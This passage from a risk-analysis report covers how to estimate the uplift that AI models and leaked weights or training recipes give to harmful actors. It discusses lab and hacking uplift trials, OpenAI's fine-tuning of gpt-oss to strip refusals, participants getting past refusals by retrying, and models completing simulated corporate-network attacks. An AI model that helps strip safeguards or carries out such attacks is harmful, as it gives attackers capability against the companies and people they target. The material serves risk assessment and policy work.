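Some of the shortfall may come from how people used the models. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits the idea that tacit knowledge is easier to pick up by watching than by reading. Novices also struggled to recognise wrong answers, and forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. However, people who used the models more did not do better in the one task with enough successes to check.

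In an essay on the trial's lessons published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, a member of the trial team points out that users can take a long time to learn to get the best from a model, and that outsiders may need months to build useful tools around it. A real group with a year to spare might therefore benefit more than the volunteers did.

Other features of the trial could make its results overstate the effect on a real project. The researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory of supplies. They simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into a complete project. If a real group would fail to set up a laboratory or obtain materials, help with later steps would make little difference. METR says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the effect of AI in the real world.

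Success in a laboratory also doesn't necessarily lead to harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future repeat of the trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. They associated that result with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is a judgement, not a measurement, but it shows why one shouldn't use a laboratory ratio directly in an estimate of harm.

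### Newer models and other tasks

The trial began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available on day 28. Models have improved greatly since then, so the results can't be used to estimate what a current model would add.

Some of the differences between studies, though, come from the tasks rather than the age of the models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices with models from roughly the same period on biology problems they could solve at a computer. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the benchmarks had scores from experts without AI, and the assisted novices beat the experts on three. Only 57 people took part, and ten of them did all the written and multiple-choice work, but the effect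 is much larger than anything in the laboratory trial. These tasks consisted of answering questions, so a model that answers questions well removed most of the difficulty.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the models often scored higher alone than when a novice was using them. The novices were discarding, or failing to ask for, some of the models' best work. An uplift trial can therefore underestimate how much a model would help someone who let it do the job, if the model can do that job alone.

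AISI has reported larger effects on planning. It found non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus with AI as with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, a news report based on AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. According to the article, internal studies also found that novices "can succeed" at hard laboratory tasks when they have a model. That claim is weaker than it may sound, because some novices in the 2025 trial succeeded without one.

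The most detailed results for a 2026 model come from Anthropic's April system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks. In one trial, biologists with doctorates had 16 hours to write a laboratory plan for a difficult but already published piece of virology. Graders counted critical failures (errors that would each guarantee that the plan failed), up to a maximum of 18.

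| Help available | Plans | Average critical failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

The Mythos Preview group did significantly better than a control group of six with only the internet. But no participant produced a complete plan, and all but two of the Mythos Preview group's plans had at least four critical failures. Opus 4.5 appears to beat the newer Opus model, but this may be because the groups were small and the people using Opus 4.5 could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three. Anthropic also notes that there is a large gap between writing even a perfect plan and carrying it out.

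In June, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Mythos 5 that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The company judged that the model did not cross its threshold for help with novel weapons, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the later Mythos 5.1, urged the company to run larger trials with people and to commission independent assessments.

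These results suggest that newer models give skilled people more help with planning. They do not show how much of the improvement carries over to laboratory work, where the evidence on novices still comes mainly from 2025 models. METR proposes running large laboratory trials every six months and using cheaper benchmarks in between. It acknowledges that this works only if a developer can tighten a model's safeguards after a worrying result, which nobody can do once the weights have leaked.

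### OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss

A developer about to release weights usually can't wait for a long trial. When OpenAI assessed gpt-oss, it relied on tests of the models themselves. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions: whether an adversary with access to the weights could train the larger model to reach the "High" level of danger in biology, chemistry or hacking, and whether releasing it would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. For biology, "High" meant that a model could give novices meaningful counterfactual help in creating known threats.

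*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI acted as the adversary to answer the first question. The company trained private copies of gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing requests and to perform as well as possible in biology or hacking. OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. This was a stricter test than measuring how often the released model refuses dangerous requests.

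In biology, the altered model scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one of OpenAI's tests and lower on the others. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High". The altered model was generally the best of the open models, though often by a small margin. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 on average and roughly three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. On most of OpenAI's tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss as released. In hacking, the extra training made little difference, and every version scored the same as o3 or lower.

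*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing what was possible, and OpenAI went ahead with the release. In the two-link chain, it found that *a* was small, because an actor could already get a model almost as good. It did not measure *b*, because nobody attempted a task both with and without gpt-oss. OpenAI used benchmark scores as a proxy for how much the model would help a real person, but the laboratory trial under way that summer shows that such scores can be a poor proxy.

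The most useful criticisms are in OpenAI's own list of limitations. OpenAI did not give the competing models the same extra training, so it underestimated what an attacker could already do with them. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, which is the safer error when deciding whether to release a model. Other limitations could have made gpt-oss look less dangerous than it is. OpenAI used fairly small training datasets and simple tools, and attackers who have the weights for years may find better ones. The scores also leave out practical differences between models, such as how much they cost to run and how often they invent facts.

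OpenAI also acknowledged that risk could creep up across successive releases, so the first question, whether the altered model reached "High", was important. If it had, the existence of a similar open model would have been a poor reason to publish another.

### Hacking and physical projects

OpenAI also tested gpt-oss and o3 in simulated computer networks, where an attacker has to carry out many steps in sequence. In August 2025, it reported that none of the models completed any of these networks without hints, but results were very different less than a year later.

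AISI built a simulation called "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a corporate network. AISI says attacks on this scale take human experts many hours, days or weeks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the simulation, in 3 of 10 runs. By May, AISI reported that a newer version of the model had completed it in 6 of 10 runs and had also solved a second simulation, which no earlier model had solved, in 3 of 10. On separate expert-level hacking tasks, AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time. No model could complete tasks at that level before April 2025.

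A model that can do all this alone has a much larger effect on a hacking project than one that only gives advice, because its user needs little skill and can run many copies at once. Attempts are also easy to repeat. If each run has an independent 30 per cent chance of success, five runs have an 83 per cent chance of at least one success. In a laboratory, by contrast, each failed attempt can take weeks of work and require a new batch of materials.

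These results still overstate what a novice could do to a real company. AISI's simulated networks are small and have no active defenders, and the attacker starts with a foothold inside. Repeated attempts on a live network may also alert its owners. For this reason, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* distinguishes between searching for flaws in published software, where an attacker can fail hundreds of times in private, and breaking into a system unnoticed.

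Trials with people show smaller effects, even in hacking. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave 157 participants a series of challenges and let half of them use AI. On the easiest complete attack, AI raised the success rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. As in the laboratory trial, novices gained most at the beginning.

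This trial is consistent with AISI's tests. It ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which came before Mythos Preview. Half of the participants with AI also met at least one refusal, and 40 per cent of those needed three or more further attempts to get an answer. Someone with leaked weights could remove the refusals, so the trial's figures may be too low for that person, even for the models it tested.

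An estimate of *b* depends more on whether the project involves hacking or physical work than on any single score. In hacking, a new model can carry out an attack for an actor who couldn't do it before, and AISI's results show that this change can happen within months. In a physical project, the actor still has to obtain materials, handle equipment and notice when something has gone wrong, even if the model's answers are perfect. *b* may still be large if missing knowledge was holding the project up, but these other obstacles limit it.

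### Choosing the control group

The tools the control group is allowed to use often determine the size of the measured uplift. If the group has only the internet, the comparison measures how much AI as a whole has added. After a leak, the relevant question is how much one more model adds, and measuring that requires a control group that also has all the models already available.

Suppose 20 per cent of people succeed at a task with a newly leaked model. The invented figures below show how the leak's apparent effect depends on what the model is compared with. The last column gives the trial size needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

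| What the control group may use | Control group's success | Apparent uplift | People needed in each group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internet only | 10% | 10 points | About 200 |
| Internet and open-weight models | 18% | 2 points | About 6,000 |
| Internet, open-weight models and closed models with safeguards | 19% | 1 point | About 25,000 |

All three figures for uplift are correct answers to different questions, and combining those answers can produce a wrong estimate. For example, an analyst might find that a leak gave a group a model it would otherwise have lacked, look up a trial whose control group had only internet access, and credit the leak with ten percentage points of uplift. Eight of those points would come from open-weight models the group could have downloaded anyway.

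Most published trials use the easier comparison. The laboratory trial and the hacking trial both gave their control groups no AI, and Anthropic says it measures biological uplift against the tools available in 2023. A fixed baseline helps to track the total danger, but it overstates what a leak of Mythos Preview would have added for an actor that already had an older model. The comparison with Opus 4.6 is closer to that actor's situation, and there critical failures fell from 6.6 with Opus 4.6 to 4.3 with Mythos Preview.

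The right comparison can change within weeks. When Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, no other model had completed AISI's 32-step attack. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so a few weeks later, in 2 of 10 runs against 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. With so few runs, a difference of one means very little. On AISI's isolated hacking tasks, according to The Decoder, Mythos Preview scored 68.6 per cent, 16 points ahead of the 52.4 per cent scored by OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4. The gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 was within the margin of error.

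Small differences between models are also very hard to measure in trials with people. METR puts the cost of the 153-person laboratory trial at $1.9 million. It says most of this was fixed and adding another model would be straightforward. A 12,000-person laboratory trial, however, is not feasible. Analysts have to compare similar models using benchmarks and use the occasional large trial to judge how much a better score helps a person.

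Safeguards in a trial also need to match the situation being studied. To estimate the effect of leaked weights, a trial should remove the safeguards from the leaked model and any open-weight models, but keep them on the closed models that the control group may use.

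## A complete estimate worked through

A full estimate must combine the actor's baseline, ability and motives with the effect of a better model on its project. The example below takes these in order for an invented leak. The numbers are illustrative, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, and none describes a real developer or group.

### The leak and the baselines

Suppose an employee of a leading developer posts the company's post-training recipe on a public forum. The recipe describes how to turn a base model into a strong reasoning model, including the order of the training stages, the settings for each, the method for generating practice tasks and a list of approaches that failed. It contains no weights, datasets or code, so anyone using it still needs a base model, chips and engineers.

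Three actors might use the recipe. For each, an analyst estimates the chance that it would pursue a harmful project with the recipe (intent), the chance that it could use the recipe if it tried (ability), and how many months sooner the project would then finish.

The first actor is a state laboratory that trains its own large models. It is already working on a similar recipe and reads everything its rivals publish, so it would have had an equivalent in about a month. Its ability is 0.9, but its intent is only 0.1 because it would probably use the recipe for ordinary research.

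A criminal group wants a better model to automate fraud. It can rent chips and hire a few engineers, which gives it an ability of 0.4. Without the recipe, it would wait six months for an open-weight model that is just as good. Its intent is 0.3, since it will go ahead only if it expects a profit.

Finally, a small group that wants to cause harm has little money and no experience of training models. Without the leak, it would have to wait 24 months for somebody else to train a suitable model, remove the safeguards and package it to run on cheap hardware. Its intent is 0.8 and its ability is 0.02.

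The months saved are for the whole harmful project, on the assumption that the lack of a good model is what holds it up.

### Discounting and adding up

The next step is to multiply the three inputs:

expected months saved = intent × ability × months saved

| Actor | Intent (illustration) | Ability (illustration) | Months saved (illustration) | Expected months saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
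| State laboratory | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Criminal group | 0.3 | 0.4 | 6 | 0.72 |
| Small group bent on harm | 0.8 | 0.02 | 24 | 0.38 |
| Total | | | | 1.19 |

The small group seems to gain by far the most before the discounts, but the criminal group accounts for 60 per cent of the total after them.

The total of 1.19 months is an average over possible outcomes, and no project will actually finish sooner by exactly that amount. The small group's 0.38 months, for instance, is the average of a 1.6 per cent chance of saving 24 months and a 98.4 per cent chance of saving nothing. The total is mainly useful for comparing one leak with another.

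If the finished model's weights had leaked instead, the small group would not have to train anything. It could rent chips and follow published instructions for running the model. If its ability rises to 0.3 and its other inputs stay the same, its expected saving becomes 0.8 × 0.3 × 24 = 5.76 months. That is 15 times its saving from the recipe and about seven times what the other two actors together gained from the recipe. The weights would help the criminals too, so a full estimate would also need new inputs for them.

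### Weighting by severity

An estimate in expected months gives equal weight to a month gained by a fraud gang and a month gained by a weapons programme. An analyst can correct for this by multiplying each actor's figure by a severity weight, which is the harm that actor's project would do relative to the fraud gang's.

| Actor | Expected months saved | Severity weight (illustration) | Weighted score |
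| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State laboratory | 0.09 | 50 | 4.5 |
| Small group bent on harm | 0.38 | 10 | 3.8 |
| Criminal group | 0.72 | 1 | 0.72 |

These weights reverse the order. The criminal group, which had the highest unweighted figure, now has the lowest score, and the state laboratory has the highest.

The weights are guesses, but the analyst may not need exact values. The small group ranks above the criminal group if its weight is above 1.9, and the state laboratory does if its weight is above 8. An analyst who is confident that a state project would do at least 20 times as much harm as the fraud can therefore rank the state laboratory above the criminal group.

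### Ranges instead of single numbers

Every input is uncertain, some much more than others. A *sensitivity analysis* shows which ones matter by changing them one at a time. The table does this for the leaked recipe, without severity weights.

| Input | Range (illustration) | Actor's expected months | Total for all three actors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Criminal group's intent | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.24 to 1.20 | 0.71 to 1.67 |
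| Criminal group's ability | 0.2 to 0.7 | 0.36 to 1.26 | 0.83 to 1.73 |
| Criminal group's months saved | 2 to 12 | 0.24 to 1.44 | 0.71 to 1.91 |
| Small group's intent | 0.5 to 0.95 | 0.24 to 0.46 | 1.05 to 1.27 |
| Small group's ability | 0.002 to 0.1 | 0.04 to 1.92 | 0.85 to 2.73 |
| Small group's months saved | 6 to 36 | 0.10 to 0.58 | 0.91 to 1.39 |

The small group's ability matters most, even though the criminal group contributes more to the central estimate. Tripling the state laboratory's intent would add only 0.18 months to the total. An analyst with time to research one question should therefore find out whether people with few resources could use the recipe.

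Several inputs may be wrong at once. Analysts usually deal with this by running a *Monte Carlo simulation*, in which a computer draws a random value for each input from its range, multiplies the values and repeats the process thousands of times. For a simple product, there is a shortcut. Suppose each of the small group's ranges has a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value, the inputs are independent, and each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The ranges then combine as follows:

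ln(*R*) = √(ln(1.9)² + ln(50)² + ln(6)²) ≈ 4.35

Each number in brackets is the top of a range divided by the bottom, and *R* is the same ratio for the result. *R* is about 77, and the small group's expected saving has a 90 per cent range of roughly 0.016 to 1.26 months. Multiplying the three lowest values, and then the three highest, would give a 570-fold range, which is too wide because the three inputs are unlikely to all be extreme in the same direction. Ability accounts for about 81 per cent of the variance on the logarithmic scale.

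The median of this distribution is 0.14 months, but the mean is 0.34 months because a small chance of a high value raises it. Reporting the median instead of the mean makes the leak look less than half as serious.

### A published estimate of the same kind

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) used the same approach to estimate the chance that one person or a very small group would cause an epidemic. He divided the population by scientific training. For each group, he estimated how many people could make a virus, how many would try in a given year, and how likely they were to start an epidemic without being stopped. He then compared the present with a future in which AI helped people plan attacks and let another 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates make a virus as complex as influenza.

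In that future, the number of people able to carry out such an attack rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The annual chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, from 0.15 to about 1 per cent, because most of the newly able people belong to groups that Righetti considers less likely to try than biologists with doctorates. The 90 per cent range for the 1 per cent estimate is 0.15 to 13 per cent. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, not counting any new safeguards.

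Intent and ability also reinforce each other. When Righetti raised only the graduates' laboratory success rate to 10 per cent, expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year. When he raised only the share who would try, to one in a million, they stayed below 33,000. When he raised both, they exceeded 100,000. A leak could raise both inputs in the invented case too, since criminals who see others using a tool may become keener to try it. If the criminal group's intent and ability both doubled, its expected saving would quadruple, from 0.72 to 2.88 months.

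The main uncertainties in Righetti's estimate were the number of trained biologists who might turn to terrorism and the small chance of an enormous epidemic. More laboratory trials would not resolve either.

### How analysts gather expert judgements

Nobody can look up most of these inputs, so analysts ask experts for them, which is called *expert elicitation*. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack and asked human experts about one of them, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity specialists they invited took part.

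The researchers first set a baseline for attacks with little or no AI. They then asked what would change if attackers had an AI system able to solve a particular benchmark task. The estimates covered the number of attackers, the number of attempts each made, the chance of success at each stage and the damage. With five levels of AI ability to consider, each expert had to provide about 50 sets of estimates.

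The experts first made their estimates alone, then discussed their disagreements in an online workshop and gave final estimates. This is a version of the *Delphi method*, which lets people learn from one another while still answering separately. For each input, the experts gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay between the limits. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, asking for these four things helps reduce overconfidence.

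The experts still made mistakes. One seems to have ignored the baseline and gave a figure three times lower. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts reported wider ranges when their views were far from the group average. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, so some took much more account of disagreement than others. The correlation doesn't show who was right, since the whole group could be wrong.

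The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which can't go above 1. In the invented case, the widest disagreement would therefore probably be over months saved. The researchers also tried using an AI model to simulate experts. Its probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, but some of its quantities were up to 70 per cent lower, so it was a less reliable substitute for experts when estimating quantities.

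No single factor explained most of the uncertainty in the nine models, so there may not always be one obvious question to research first. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, which they publish so that other experts can see where they disagree.

Agreement can also be misleading. Righetti had six subject-matter experts and five *superforecasters*, people with strong records of prediction, review his estimate. Their medians were close to his, but they had read a draft with his figures and reasoning, which may have moved their answers closer to his. Even so, some of their 90 per cent ranges for the same input did not overlap.

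Subject knowledge doesn't guarantee good forecasts either. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters predicted the results of the 153-person laboratory trial more accurately than experts in biosecurity or virology did. Forecasts of the wider biological risk converged after people saw the trial's results and one another's answers. People may have learned from what they saw, but they also tend to move towards a group's view, and there has been no outbreak to check the new forecasts against. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said that even baselines are hard to set in biology, because the data are uncertain and much laboratory skill is tacit.

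### The AI 2027 security forecast

Righetti and Murray's team estimated what people could do with AI, whereas Romeo Dean tried to quantify theft in *Security Forecast* (2025). His forecast is part of AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over most AI research by the end of 2027. In the scenario, an American company called OpenBrain and a Chinese one called DeepCent race to build the most advanced systems.

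Dean adapted RAND's five security levels. A developer reaches a level for its model weights if it has a 95 per cent chance of stopping a given class of attacker from stealing them within two months. In December 2024, he put leading American start-ups at level 2, partly because around 1,000 employees at each could work with the weights. This starting point is plausible, because in January 2026 participants in discussions reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) thought that security at many AI laboratories was still closer to that of a university or a start-up.

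Dean also assumed that 0.5 per cent of the employees with access to important secrets were leaking them to the other side, a rate he based on the Manhattan Project. That gives five people out of 1,000 in 2024, and he had the number rising to 20 out of 2,000 by the end of 2026. He expected secrets to be harder to protect than weights because a thief has to move so much less data. He put the difference at about a millionfold, but his figures of 1 kilobyte and 2 terabytes a month differ by a factor of two billion.

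For other inputs, Dean polled people at two AI security workshops. At one, 21 of 27 people agreed that a state would most likely steal a leading American model's weights before 2030. At the other, only about ten people answered the more detailed questions.

In the resulting forecast, China steals the weights of OpenBrain's best model in early 2027. The US government then helps the company improve its security, and protection of the weights reaches level 5 around December 2027. Dean dates level 5 protection of secrets to 2028 in his text but to December 2027 in his table.

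The weakest assumption is that technology and governments will move as fast as they do in the rest of the scenario. In the small poll, the estimated chance that a very large American computing cluster would reach level 5 before 2028 was 41.5 per cent. Dean raised that estimate because the scenario has faster progress and more government involvement, and made level 5 by about the end of 2027 his central prediction. Readers who doubt the scenario's pace therefore have little reason to accept that date.

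The forecast also doesn't fully estimate uplift, because Dean gives no separate figure for how much time the theft saves China. For sabotage, he did estimate how fast each side's research would have gone without the other's attacks. DeepCent is about six months behind before the theft. If it would have stayed that far behind, the stolen weights save it roughly six months at most in getting a model of that quality.

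### Subtracting what defenders gain

The invented recipe is on a public forum, so defenders can read it too. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, this helps defenders little if they already had the knowledge or can't use it. If the knowledge is new to them, the benefit depends on how many more people start looking for a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard that solution is to spread.

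Their examples show how much the last two conditions matter. A company can fix a flaw in its website for every user at once. But when a researcher showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, owners had no simple and complete remedy short of replacing their locks with a different system. For some dangers, knowledge that helps attackers barely helps defenders, as with a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge, which doesn't help anyone design a better bunker.

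To subtract the defenders' gain, an analyst has to express it in the same unit as the attackers'. Suppose the criminal group's fraud costs victims $1 million a month and would end on the same date whenever it began. An expected head start of 0.72 months then adds $720,000 of harm. The defenders' gain is roughly:

chance the knowledge is new to them × chance they turn it into a fix × share of targets the fix reaches × losses it could prevent

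With illustrative values of 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 and $3 million, the gain is $360,000, which halves the net harm from the criminal group from $720,000 to $360,000. If the fix depended on millions of people changing their habits and reached only 5 per cent of them, the gain would be $30,000 and the net harm $690,000.

The chance that the recipe is new to defenders may be well below 0.5. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that large technology companies defend against some misuse of AI, and that these companies employ many AI researchers and are the most likely to make such discoveries themselves. They tentatively conclude that in a significant fraction of cases, publishing AI research will do more to help misuse than to prevent it.

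### When a few months' delay is worth having

A leak that saves an attacker several months takes that time away from everyone else, but the loss matters only if something protective would have happened in those months. Suppose a group will carry out a single attack in month 10 if the recipe leaks and in month 16 if it doesn't. A new defence would stop the attack if it were ready in time.

| Defence ready | Attack in month 10, with the leak | Attack in month 16, without it | Does the delay prevent the harm? |
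| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Month 8 | Fails | Fails | No |
| Month 14 | Succeeds | Fails | Yes |
| Month 20 | Succeeds | Succeeds | No |

The delay prevents the attack only if the defence becomes ready between the two dates. Otherwise the result is the same, except that a successful attack comes six months later.

The $720,000 of extra fraud depends on the same condition, that something, such as new checks by banks, would end the scheme on a fixed date. An earlier start would then give the gang more time to commit fraud. If the gang would operate for two years whenever it started, the leak would make the losses happen sooner without adding to them.

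The right length for a delay depends on the defence. A short delay is often enough to fix software. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the students who replicated GPT-2, told Shevlane and Dafoe that delays in disclosing software flaws often last only about a month, and criticised OpenAI for withholding its model for much longer. But if people need a year to learn to distrust a convincing fake, a month does very little, and the comparison with software would support a longer delay or a different defence.

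In biology, a delay could be very valuable if governments used it. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if language models gained certain abilities. *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, a summary of the same survey, reports that experts lowered their forecasts almost to the original level when assuming measures such as compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders and safeguards on the models.

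Suppose those measures will take effect in a year and bring the risk back to 0.3 per cent. Keeping the abilities out of reach for the first six months would then cut the chance of such an epidemic by about 0.6 percentage points. According to the summary, models already had some of these abilities, so withholding those can no longer gain time. If the weights had leaked, safeguards on the model would no longer help, and protection would depend on outside measures such as DNA screening.
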